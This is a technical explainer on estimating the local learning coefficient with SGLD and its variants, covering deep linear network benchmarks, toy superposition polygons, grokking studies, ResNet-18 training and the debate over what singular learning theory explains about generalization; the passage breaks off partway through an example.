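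The test shows that SGLD gets the scale of the LLC right in networks far too large for traditional samplers, but it is not enough to confirm that the estimates are accurate to within a few per cent at an arbitrary minimum.

### Why theory does not promise success

Existing theory does not guarantee even this much success. Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. Each entry of the product W_N⋯W₁ is a polynomial of degree N, because each of its terms contains one weight from every layer. Squaring the error gives a loss of degree 2N, so the gradient grows as the cube of the distance for two layers and as the 39th power for twenty.

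Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed in 1996 that Langevin steps with exact gradients can fail to converge for some losses with degenerate minima. Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that such a sampler diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

A single parameter w with loss w⁴ shows how this happens. A downhill step moves w by 2εnβw³. If |w| is greater than 1/√(εnβ), the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The gradient is larger there, so each step overshoots by more than the last, and w soon becomes too large for a computer to represent. With a million data points, β = 1/log n and a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the threshold for |w| is about 5.3.

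However, an exact sampler would spend nearly all its time within 0.1 of this minimum. Gaussian noise will eventually push the chain past any threshold, but the chance of this happening within 50,000 steps is negligible. The divergence theorems describe the chain's long-run behaviour, but an LLC estimate needs only a limited run near the starting point. In a large network, steep directions bring the threshold much closer, so chains sometimes do diverge.

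This reasoning makes the success of short chains plausible but doesn't prove that they sample the right distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining this success an open problem. They note that proving convergence on a bounded region would not be enough, because the sampler in their experiments has a tether but no boundary. They consider the central question to be which region a chain effectively explores in practice.

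Small batches can also cause errors where the standard conditions hold. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied convex losses whose gradients grow at most linearly, with a fixed step size inversely proportional to the number of data points. As the number of data points grew, the posterior narrowed, but the distribution that SGLD settled into did not approach it. SGLD's distribution stayed close to that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no injected noise. The cause is the variance of the batch gradients. In linear regression, an important part of that variance comes from the errors that remain on individual examples even at the best parameters.

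Like the comparison with MALA, the first deep linear test contained no such errors, because Lau and colleagues used the target network's exact outputs as the correct answers. Good results on these networks therefore don't show that a batch size of 500 is large enough for real data.

### Building minima with a known LLC

*From Global to Local*, the benchmark that Hitchcock and Hoogland published in 2025 and have since revised, corrects the mismatch between the minimum and the formula. They construct each minimum so that they can calculate its own LLC. All layers in a network have the same width d, and the construction starts with matrices of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in any row or column. The rank of such a matrix is its number of ones, and the ranks of the products are just as easy to find.

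They build two kinds of minima:

- At a *special* minimum, every layer has ones in the first r places on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every layer and every product of neighbouring layers then has rank r, the lowest rank that still allows the full product to have rank r. This is the most degenerate kind of minimum, and Aoyagi's formula gives its LLC exactly. The (2, 2) row in the table above is an example.
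- At a *generic* minimum, each layer has a random number of ones in shuffled positions. Here the formula doesn't generally apply. The program instead searches for every highest possible combination of ranks that is compatible with those of the chosen minimum, calculates a value for each, and takes the smallest.

Weights of zero and one would be unrealistic, so the next step randomly changes the coordinates between layers. Each layer Wᵢ becomes PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹, where the matrices Pᵢ are invertible. This preserves all the ranks and therefore the LLC. The matrices stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most about 1.65, to keep the weights at a size the sampler can handle.

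Special minima are available at any scale, and the benchmark has four classes of them, named 100K, 1M, 10M and 100M after their approximate parameter counts. The search for generic minima becomes too slow as the number of rank combinations grows, so those networks have at most about 10,000 parameters, with 2 to 5 layers and widths of 5 to 50. (The paper's restatement of Aoyagi's formula contains a slip, a maximum in place of a minimum in the condition on unselected layers. It makes no difference here, because with equal widths the set includes every layer.)

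### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD and four variants of it:

- RMSProp-SGLD divides each parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its gradients, so flat directions get longer steps than steep ones.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradients themselves over recent steps.
- SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the weights momentum, which friction gradually removes.
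- SGNHT (the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction during the run.

Each sampler ran on 100 learning problems per setting, with a single chain of 50,000 steps, the first 90% of them burn-in. The dataset had a million examples, the batch size was 500, γ was 1 and β was 1/log n. The researchers varied the step size and recorded the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive for underestimates, and the proportion of runs that ended in NaN.

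Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. The average excludes these runs, so SGLD's best results cover only the networks on which it did not diverge. At smaller step sizes, it was stable but inaccurate.

RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less between networks. Their advantage was clear in the 1M and 10M classes, less clear at 100K, and narrower at 100M than at 10M. This suggests that the best sampler depends on network size, although there is no simple trend across the four classes.

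The small networks gave a different ranking. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall when the comparison included both special and generic minima. All five samplers gave more variable estimates at the special minima, but their average errors changed in different ways:

| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD | Accurate or slightly high | Consistently too high |
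| SGHMC, SGNHT | Similar average accuracy, more scatter | Similar average accuracy, less scatter |

Raising the step size did not correct SGLD's underestimates at special minima, and it caused more runs to fail. A likely reason is that the loss at these points grows as the fourth power of distance in some directions. With the benchmark's n and β, a sampler has to spread much farther along a direction with loss w⁴ than along one with loss ½w² before the loss confines it, and random steps take roughly 90 times as long to cover that distance. The steep directions limit how long the steps can be.

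Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic minima. The adaptation itself is a possible cause worth testing. When step sizes depend on the sampler's position, the sampled distribution shifts unless the update includes a correction term, and their pseudocode for these samplers has none.

These differences can make comparisons between two points in training misleading. The minima with ranks (2, 2) and (6, 6) both have an LLC of 42. If SGLD behaves there as it did in the benchmark, its estimate will be too low at (2, 2) and about right at (6, 6). The estimated LLC would then rise as a network moved from (2, 2) to (6, 6), even though the true LLC is the same at both. The benchmark did not follow networks along such paths, so it doesn't show how large this false rise would be.

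### Is the order right, if not the value?

Researchers who track the LLC during training often care more about whether it rises or falls than about its value. So Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured the order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs of networks for which the estimates are in the same order as the true LLCs. In the larger classes, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Both also got the order right at step sizes too small to give accurate values. One would expect this if short steps reduce all the estimates by a similar proportion.

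Most of the pairs are easy to rank, which makes the result less encouraging for studies of training. In the 10M class, widths range from 500 to 2,000 and the number of layers from 2 to 20. Aoyagi's formula puts the LLC of every special minimum in this class between about 0.26 and 0.47 times d², so most of the variation comes from the width. By a rough calculation, ranking the networks by width alone, without sampling, would put more than nine pairs in ten in the right order. Guessing 0.38d² for every network would typically be off by only 10 to 15%.

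Checkpoints from a single training run all have the same architecture, so differences in width can't help order them by LLC. A more relevant test would fix the width and depth and vary only the ranks. For example, the (10, 2) and (8, 4) minima of the small network have LLCs of 50 and 44, so a sampler would have to detect a 12% difference from local geometry alone. The published order preservation rates pool networks of different widths, so they don't measure how well a sampler does this.

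### Choosing a step size without the answer

When comparing special and generic minima, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that produced the most accurate average. This compares the samplers fairly at their best, but it requires knowing the true LLC. For an ordinary network, you can't tell from an estimate whether it is correct.

A quadratic loss with two directions, of curvature 1 and 0.0001, illustrates the difficulty. The true LLC is 1, half from each direction. The table gives the expected SGLD estimate with exact gradients and otherwise the settings of the benchmark:

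| Step size | Steep direction | Flat direction | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.81 | 0.44 | 2.25 |

The estimate is correct at a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁶ because two errors cancel. Numerical error inflates the contribution of the steep direction, while the tether and limited chain length reduce that of the flat direction. Someone who didn't know the true value would see the estimate rise steadily from 0.65 to 2.25 and have no reason to choose 1.00. The same step size would not produce the same cancellation in a network with a different mix of curvatures. An average error of zero at a single step size is therefore weak evidence that a sampler is exploring correctly. Small errors across a wide range of step sizes, which the adaptive samplers achieved, are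 much better evidence, because this kind of cancellation would not occur at all of them.

RMSProp-SGLD fails visibly when its step size is too large. Its loss trace shows large spikes, and its estimates jump to values orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, the highest possible LLC. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, without an obvious warning in the loss trace. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count RMSProp-SGLD's sudden failure as an advantage, and they saw a similar contrast with plain SGLD on an attention head, where no exact value is available. However, these signs don't reveal steps that are too small, and the ceiling of half the parameter count is too high to catch moderate errors. In the worked example, where the true value is 42, an estimate could reach 100 without exceeding the ceiling.

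In practice, people choose the settings from diagnostics alone and accept the result. Neither test has fully examined this procedure. Lau and colleagues came closer, since they tuned each size class by their general recommendations on acceptance probabilities and loss traces. But they say those recommendations came largely from their experience with deep linear networks, so the test was not independent of them. A stricter test would fix the recommendations in advance, apply them to new kinds of networks, and only then calculate the true LLCs.

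New kinds of networks are also needed because deep linear networks lack a form of degeneracy that other models can have. In a deep linear network, the LLC at a minimum always equals half the local codimension, the number of dimensions by which the set of minima falls short of filling the parameter space. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite this as a result of Lehalleur and Rimányi and warn that in other models half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the minima of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form two crossing lines in a plane, so half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC at the origin is 1/4. A sampler that handles this extra degeneracy badly could still pass every test on deep linear networks.

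Exact values for other models are still scarce. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* computes the learning coefficient of any two-variable polynomial loss with rational coefficients, and its number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. The paper applies it to networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same weights in every layer, so depth can increase without adding parameters, and proposes using the exact values to calibrate samplers. Such models could test samplers on kinds of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack, but with only two parameters they can't show how a sampler performs with millions.

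## Small nonlinear networks whose solutions are understood

Few nonlinear networks have a known LLC, but researchers understand some small ones well enough to know which solutions training can reach and how those solutions work. There are three separate tests for LLC estimates on such networks. The estimates should be close to the true LLC, be lower for more degenerate solutions, and change when training moves the network from one solution to another. An estimator that always returned half the true LLC would fail the first test and pass the other two.

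### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a network that has to store more features than it has hidden units. The version in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* has six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs, and its task is to reproduce its input. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

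where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. In every example exactly one input is non-zero, with a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. If two arrows point in similar directions, activating one input also produces some output for the other, and negative biases suppress this interference.

The researchers derived a formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. In the hexagon, the six arrows have length 1.32 and point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and every bias is −0.62. The pentagon stores only five inputs, with arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. Its sixth output is always zero, because the sixth bias is negative and the sixth arrow is too short to overcome it. In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth arrow has length zero and the sixth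 bias is 1/12, which is the average value of the missing input and therefore the best constant guess.

At these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. In the variant, these three numbers affect the loss again, so λ = 8.5.

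| Solution | Loss | True λ | λ̂ | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon with positive sixth bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

These estimates come from ten chains of 10,000 steps at each solution, with 5,000 data points and γ = 0.1. All three are close to the true values but 6 to 17% too high. Two are slightly above 9, the highest possible LLC for a network with 18 parameters. The errors are about as large as the standard deviations, but those are for single chains, and an average over several chains should be more precise. If each average includes at least six of the ten chains, all three are two or more standard errors too high.

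How the chains were selected may contribute to this. The researchers discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, and chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed. This rule removes chains that have escaped to another solution, but it also removes chains with a low average loss.

The estimates are in the right order as far as the order can be checked against theory. The pentagon has a lower estimate than the hexagon under identical settings, and the estimates for the two solutions with λ = 8.5 differ by no more than the scatter.

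The other 15 known families of solutions are squares, with four arrows of length 1 at right angles. In some of them, large negative biases switch off the outputs of one or more corners. The estimates range from 0 to 6.2. The estimate is 0 when all four corners and the two unused outputs are off, which is exactly right, since small changes to such a network have no effect. The true LLCs of the other squares are unknown. Their active corners have biases of exactly zero, which puts them on the kink of the ReLU, where the loss curves differently on different sides. In a smaller model with four inputs, counting directions gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 for the same square, depending on the side.

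The estimates for the squares fall as more corners switch off, as expected, because each switched-off corner leaves more weights free to change. But the researchers used smaller steps at the more degenerate solutions to stop chains from escaping. The step size was 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the pentagons and the hexagon, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the most degenerate squares, with the same number of steps. In a quadratic loss, a direction would need about 100 times the curvature at the smaller step size to reach the same fraction of its full contribution to the estimate. The difference in step size could therefore explain some of the order among the squares.

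### Opposite staircases

To follow the estimate during training, the researchers started networks near a high-loss square and trained them by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data). In a minority of 30 runs, the network moved from one known solution to another. Typically, such a run went from a square with one corner switched off to a full square, and then to a pentagon. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and the LLC estimate rose at each step.

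The estimate changes at the right times, to within the smoothing of its curve, which averages six estimates taken 30 epochs apart. The loss curve shows the same transitions at the same times, so the estimate wasn't needed to detect them. Unlike the loss curve, though, the estimate also indicates that each new solution is less degenerate than the last.

The values along these curves are much less reliable than those in the table. The step size was 0.001 for the whole run, 20 times the largest used for the table, and the escaping chains mentioned earlier made the estimates negative at the most degenerate squares. According to the paper, the order remains correct even then. The correct order is only weak evidence that the estimates measure degeneracy, because solutions with a higher loss generally have a lower LLC in this model. A chain that escapes from a high-loss square can lower its loss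 further, which makes its estimate more negative, so the order could be right even if the estimates reflected only how far the loss can drop.

The exact LLCs passed a separate test that didn't involve SGLD. The free energy formula predicts that the Bayesian posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

The left side is the hexagon's advantage in loss, 1.5 is the difference in λ, and 2.75 is a correction for the prior, which favors the pentagon's smaller weights. The two sides are equal at n ≈ 601. When the researchers sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Without the correction, the predicted switch would be at about 445, so the terms that don't grow with n still matter at this sample size. The researchers never saw ordinary training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which shows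 that a transition in the posterior need not occur during training.

### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorize it first, answering the training pairs correctly and the withheld pairs badly. Much later, their accuracy on the withheld pairs rises abruptly, a delayed generalization called grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solves the task with a circuit built on Fourier frequencies. Grokking is a more demanding test of timing than the polygons, because the network changes its solution while its training accuracy stays the same.

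At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, a team estimated the LLC of networks with one hidden layer trained on this task. Each network converted the two numbers into vectors, applied a separate linear map to each, added the results, and passed the sum through a smooth activation function (GELU) and a final linear layer. For each of five prime moduli from 23 to 53, the team trained five networks, ran SGLD around the final weights with fixed settings, and averaged the results.

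The estimates rose almost exactly in proportion to p, with a slope of about 8. In the team's theory, the smallest effective dimension of a network of this kind that solves the task is 4p, so they reported an estimate about twice the theoretical value. The gap may be larger, because they wrote the volume law as ε^(d/2) and called d the learning coefficient, whereas λ is half of d. If their sampler returned λ̂ in the usual sense, it should be compared with 2p, and the estimate is about four times the theoretical value.

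They suggested that the sampler was exploring weights that implement at least two circuits at once, whereas the theory assumed one. All the trained networks had at least four circuits, each using its own frequency. But the number of circuits had little effect on the estimate. At p = 53, the networks had between four and seven circuits, and their estimates stayed within about 10% of one another. Network size also had little effect, since the estimates grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

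To study memorization on its own, the team replaced addition with a random table of answers, symmetric in the two inputs, that a network could only memorize. Up to a table size of p = 25, the estimates grew roughly as 0.8p² plus a constant. Since 0.8 was the fraction of the table used for training, the estimates grew with the number of memorized entries. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks were too small to memorize well.

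At p = 25, the two formulas give about 500 for memorizing and 200 for generalizing, even without the constant. The estimate should be larger for memorizing if memorization requires more information. However, the random table and the addition table define different losses, so this does not compare two solutions to the same task. The ranges of p in which the team trusted the results also overlap only between 23 and 25.

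### Searching at right angles to the gradient

The team then estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints during training. To stop the sampler from sliding downhill where a checkpoint was not a minimum, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient at that checkpoint, using the same gradient direction throughout the chain. They also adjusted the temperature.

The restriction discards little of the estimate, because it removes one direction out of thousands, and in a quadratic loss one direction contributes at most ½. But it removes only the slope at the starting point, so the estimate can still be negative. For example, the loss w₁ − w₂² + w₂⁴ has its gradient along w₁ at the origin, so the sampler may move only along w₂. The loss also falls on both sides of the origin along w₂, so the origin is a critical point of the restricted loss but not a minimum.

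With this method, the team found that the estimate followed the loss on withheld data, although it used only training data, and that it detected the transition from memorizing to generalizing. A reader of their write-up replied that he could not tell from the LLC curve where generalization began. The estimate did start to rise more steeply, but the falling training loss alone could explain that. The team showed curves for two networks, which is too few to establish whether the estimate shows when generalization begins.

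### Formulas for a grokking network

A simpler network makes it possible to derive the coefficients. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied modular addition in a network with K hidden units whose activation function squares its input. Each unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four changes nothing, so 3p − 1 of its 3p directions can affect the output. If the units are in general position, with no special relationships among them, and there aren't too many of them, the coefficient is

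λ = ½K(3p − 1)

Cullen and colleagues use this formula for the generalizing solution that appears late in training. For memorization, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random initial values and only the outgoing weights learn. The network is then a linear model, with λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. They also show that if any network stays close enough to its initial weights to behave like a linear model, its λ is half the rank of its Fisher information matrix. This rank is the number of parameter directions that affect the network's predictions.

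Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. Taken at face value, the formulas give the opposite order. For their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing value is at most about 27,000 and the generalizing value is about 81,000. One reason is that the memorization formula leaves out the incoming weights, so the two values describe different sets of free parameters. They also note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower the generalizing value. The network would have to use about a third of its units or fewer for that value to fall below the upper limit for memorization.

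The number of training examples also limits λ. The main experiment trained on 40% of the addition table, or about 1,120 pairs with 53 outputs each, for a total of about 59,500 output values. Changing the weights without changing any of these outputs leaves the training loss unchanged, so at a smooth set of minima like the one the formula assumes, λ can't exceed half the number of output values, or about 29,800. The formula's 81,000 is therefore impossible for the training loss at this width. At p = 53 and this training fraction, the formula stays below the limit only up to about 375 hidden units.

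### How well the estimates match

Cullen and colleagues fix the sampler's settings and interpret the estimates only up to an unknown scale. They don't claim that the estimates have the right value, but they find that the final estimate grows linearly with p and with K.

This agrees with their formula, but also with simpler explanations. The number of parameters, 3pK, and the upper limit for memorization also grow linearly in both quantities, so an estimator that returned a fixed fraction of the parameter count would pass the same test.

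The result for K also differs from the hackathon team's finding that size had little effect. Cullen and colleagues conclude that their wider networks are not just narrow solutions with unused units added, because then the LLC would be the same at every width. The two experiments used different activation functions, architectures and settings, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

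The evidence on timing is stronger. Cullen and colleagues averaged the curves of 100 networks with different random seeds. The LLC estimate climbed to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on withheld data rose sharply. Training accuracy reached its maximum early and was flat while the estimate changed. They saw similar patterns with other moduli, widths and training settings.

However, Cullen and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure, the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures of the loss. It followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the network generalized. Afterwards the estimate kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think the network keeps getting simpler while the loss becomes steeper in the directions that still matter.

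The sampler settings could also explain the close match. The sampler ran with nβ = 30 and γ = 5, using 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws per chain at a step size of 10⁻⁴. In a quadratic loss, a perfect sampler with these settings returns ½·30c/(30c + 5) for a direction of curvature c. When c is well below 1/6, this is about 3c, which is proportional to the curvature. Short chains reduce the factor of 3 but keep the proportionality. If most curvatures are low, the LLC estimate is therefore roughly a rescaled Hessian trace. The estimate and the trace diverge when a few directions become steep, because each direction can add at most ½ to the estimate but any amount to the trace. The match in timing may therefore reflect ordinary curvature more than the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC.

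Larger learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak of the LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues suggest this is because fast learning avoids sharp memorizing solutions, but they call this an interpretation, not a result they derived from theory.

### How far exact answers reach

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) cites a 2009 result by Aoyagi for networks with one input and tanh activations, and a later one for ReLU networks. Cullen and colleagues, however, write that to their knowledge no earlier work had given a closed formula for a network with nonlinear activations. Kurumadani adds upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer, any number of inputs and outputs, and any activation function that equals its power series, such as tanh or swish.

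Take a tanh network with one input, one output and ten hidden units, where the correct output is always zero and all 20 weights are zero. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the outgoing and incoming weights of unit i, the output near this point is

x·Σaᵢbᵢ − (x³/3)·Σaᵢbᵢ³ + …

The loss is small when all of these sums are small. When the weights are small, the sums with higher powers of b are small almost automatically, so they restrict the weights less.

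Kurumadani gives a rule for computing the bound. Add the exponents of b in the series, smallest first, until the total reaches the number of incoming weights, counting only a fraction of the last exponent if needed. The bound on λ is half the number of exponents used. In this example the exponents are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and there are 10 incoming weights. The total reaches 10 with 1, 3, 5 and a seventh of 7, so λ is at most 11/7, or about 1.57. This equals Aoyagi's exact value and is far below 10, half the parameter count. For swish, the exponents are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound is 1.75.

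With more than one input, the bound can be well above the true value. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and a target of zero, the bound is 50, while the exact coefficient is 37.5. An LLC estimate above the bound is too high, but one below it may still be too high or too low.

The bounds don't cover the networks described above. The toy autoencoder uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so has no power series there. Modular addition has discrete inputs, which Kurumadani says require separate treatment. For polynomial activations such as squaring, the paper covers only the case where the target needs no hidden units, and it leaves deeper networks to future work.

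The tanh networks with one input could still provide a new test for samplers, because their exact coefficients are available at any width, including sizes well beyond two parameters. A coefficient such as 11/7 is not half of a whole number, so it cannot be found by counting directions and halving the total. It reflects the kind of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack.

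## ResNet-18, compressed language models and the meaning of "complexity"

Nobody knows the true LLC of a network that recognizes photographs or predicts text, but researchers can still check whether the estimates behave as a measure of complexity should. Lau and colleagues did this by changing how they trained an image classifier. Other researchers compared the estimates with how much a trained language model can be compressed before its performance suffers. The interpretation of both results depends on what "complexity" means, which is disputed.

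### Training methods and an image classifier

ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated the LLC throughout training. They separately varied the learning rate (the length of each training step), the batch size and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next). High learning rates, small batches and high momentum tend to improve accuracy on new data without an explicit penalty in the loss, an effect called implicit regularization.

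In each case, stronger regularization went with higher test accuracy and a lower LLC estimate. The learning rate and batch size experiments used no momentum at first, and repeating them with momentum led to very similar conclusions. The estimate also fell under a stronger L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss. Most runs reached zero training loss, but their LLC estimates still differed.

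Theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker) models the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous medium. It finds that, with reasonable settings, if the weights settle locally, they follow a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is. Tempering makes the loss count for less. In the earlier example of solutions A and B, halving the weight on the loss would keep the more degenerate solution ahead up to about 18,200 examples instead of 9,100. If higher learning rates and smaller batches act like a higher temperature, as researchers often assume, they should favor solutions with a lower LLC.

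Only the order of the estimates is meaningful here. Lau and colleagues say that they cannot calibrate the values, and they recommend comparing networks that differ in only one factor. They also did not study how the factors interact. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the estimate would predict accuracy across training methods, for example when comparing a network trained with small batches to one trained with an L2 penalty.

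Even the order could partly come from the sampler. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalization, which divides the signals inside the network by their standard deviation. Doubling the weights that feed into such a step changes neither the network's output nor the true LLC. But a displacement of fixed length is then half as large relative to the weights, so the curvature of the loss in those weights falls to a quarter. With the same tether and temperature, a direction that contributed half of its full share to the estimate now contributes a fifth of its full share.

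Training tends to lengthen these weights. Rescaling them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to them and, by Pythagoras' theorem, each plain gradient step makes them longer. They grow faster when the steps are larger or the gradients are noisier. A high learning rate, small batches and high momentum could therefore lower the estimate without changing the true LLC. However, the L2 penalty shortens the weights, which should raise the estimate, and the estimate fell. This is evidence that weight length is not the whole explanation.

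Small differences in training loss could also matter. With the usual loss for classifiers, curvature shrinks toward zero as the error does. In a two-class problem, an example that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and the curvature of that loss with respect to the network's output is also about 0.01. At probability 0.999, both are about 0.001. Two networks whose losses look like zero on a graph could therefore differ tenfold in curvature. Repeating the estimates at matched training losses, with the tether scaled to the size of each network's weights, would show how much of the pattern remains.

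### Skalse's objection

Suppose that the more accurate networks do have lower LLCs. It is tempting to conclude that they generalize better because they are simpler. Joar Skalse (2023) rejected this kind of explanation in a forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. His argument runs as follows:

1. A large network can express many functions that fit its training data but fail on new data. Redundant parameters reduce this freedom too little to explain why networks generalize.
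2. Networks must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some of the fitting functions and not others, and this bias must favor simple functions.
3. In a Bayesian learner, the inductive bias depends on the prior over the parameters and on the parameter-function map, the rule that turns a setting of the weights into a function.
4. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Its theorems say that regions with a low learning coefficient eventually dominate the posterior, whatever functions those regions express.
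5. The theory therefore cannot explain why neural networks generalize, unless one adds the assumption that a low coefficient goes with a simple function.

Skalse illustrated the fourth step with a learning machine that has 15 parameters and produces polynomials of degree 4. The solutions that commenters list imply the formula

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Many polynomials pass through the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argued that this machine favors x⁴ over simpler ones because more directions in parameter space leave x⁴ unchanged.

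If this formula is right, the example fails. When the LLC is computed for matching a whole polynomial over a range of inputs, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, whether or not its target value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. The multiplicity still favors the simpler function, since it can reach 11 for the constant function 1 but only 7 for x⁴. In the comments, Skalse agreed that the example was pathological for other reasons. His general argument doesn't depend on it, because Lau and colleagues later built an example that works.

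*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputes the fourth step. Foré is right that the learning coefficient λ depends on the parameter-function map, along with the data distribution and the prior. λ determines the Bayesian generalization error, which is about λ/n for large n, but this theorem holds whether the map is good or bad. With 50,000 training images, a λ of 1,000 gives an error of 0.02, while a λ of half ResNet-18's parameter count would give more than 100. The theorem doesn't determine which of these to expect for photographs.

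Murfet replied that he thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all. He agrees that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory does reduce this second question to smaller ones. The Gibbs generalization error, a related measure, exceeds the lowest achievable loss by (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from Watanabe's theory. One would then have to explain why neural networks have a low λ, a low ν and a low achievable loss.

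Murfet also accepted that popular accounts had led readers to believe more than the theory shows. He saw the theory's value, for now, in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. But the organization FAR.AI still made the stronger claim in its summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, writing that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

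Skalse also objected to the infinite-data limit. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a wide range of learning machines generalize given unlimited data, so the puzzle is how they generalize from limited data. A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the theory's approximation errors can be very large for high-dimensional systems such as neural networks when data is finite. Murfet replied that only experiments can show whether the limit is informative. He pointed to the toy autoencoder, where the free energy formula worked with relatively few examples, and left the question open for large language models.

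Skalse's own explanation relies on the parameter-function map. He argues that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that training works roughly like picking a random setting that fits the data. A function is simple in this sense if a short program can compute it (low Kolmogorov complexity). Louis (2024) presents a related bound on the generalization error. Its main term is −log P(S)/m, where m is the number of training examples and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit them. Since −log P(S) is a kind of free energy, the two approaches have more in common than the dispute suggests.

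A reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that Skalse's explanation doesn't single out neural networks either. The only mathematical guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of complex functions, and polynomial fitting satisfies the same limit but generalizes badly. Both explanations therefore need a further fact about neural networks.

### Complex for the model, simple for the task

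Lau and colleagues concede part of Skalse's point. The LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular model to implement, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the task. They agree that it would be tautological to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC.

Their example is a machine with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

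Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complex one, such as a table of random answers. We assume that the loss is the mean squared error and that the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1.

- If f₂ is the correct answer, the minimum is at w = 0 and the loss is w¹⁶. It stays below ε as long as w is less than ε^(1/16), so λ = 1/16.
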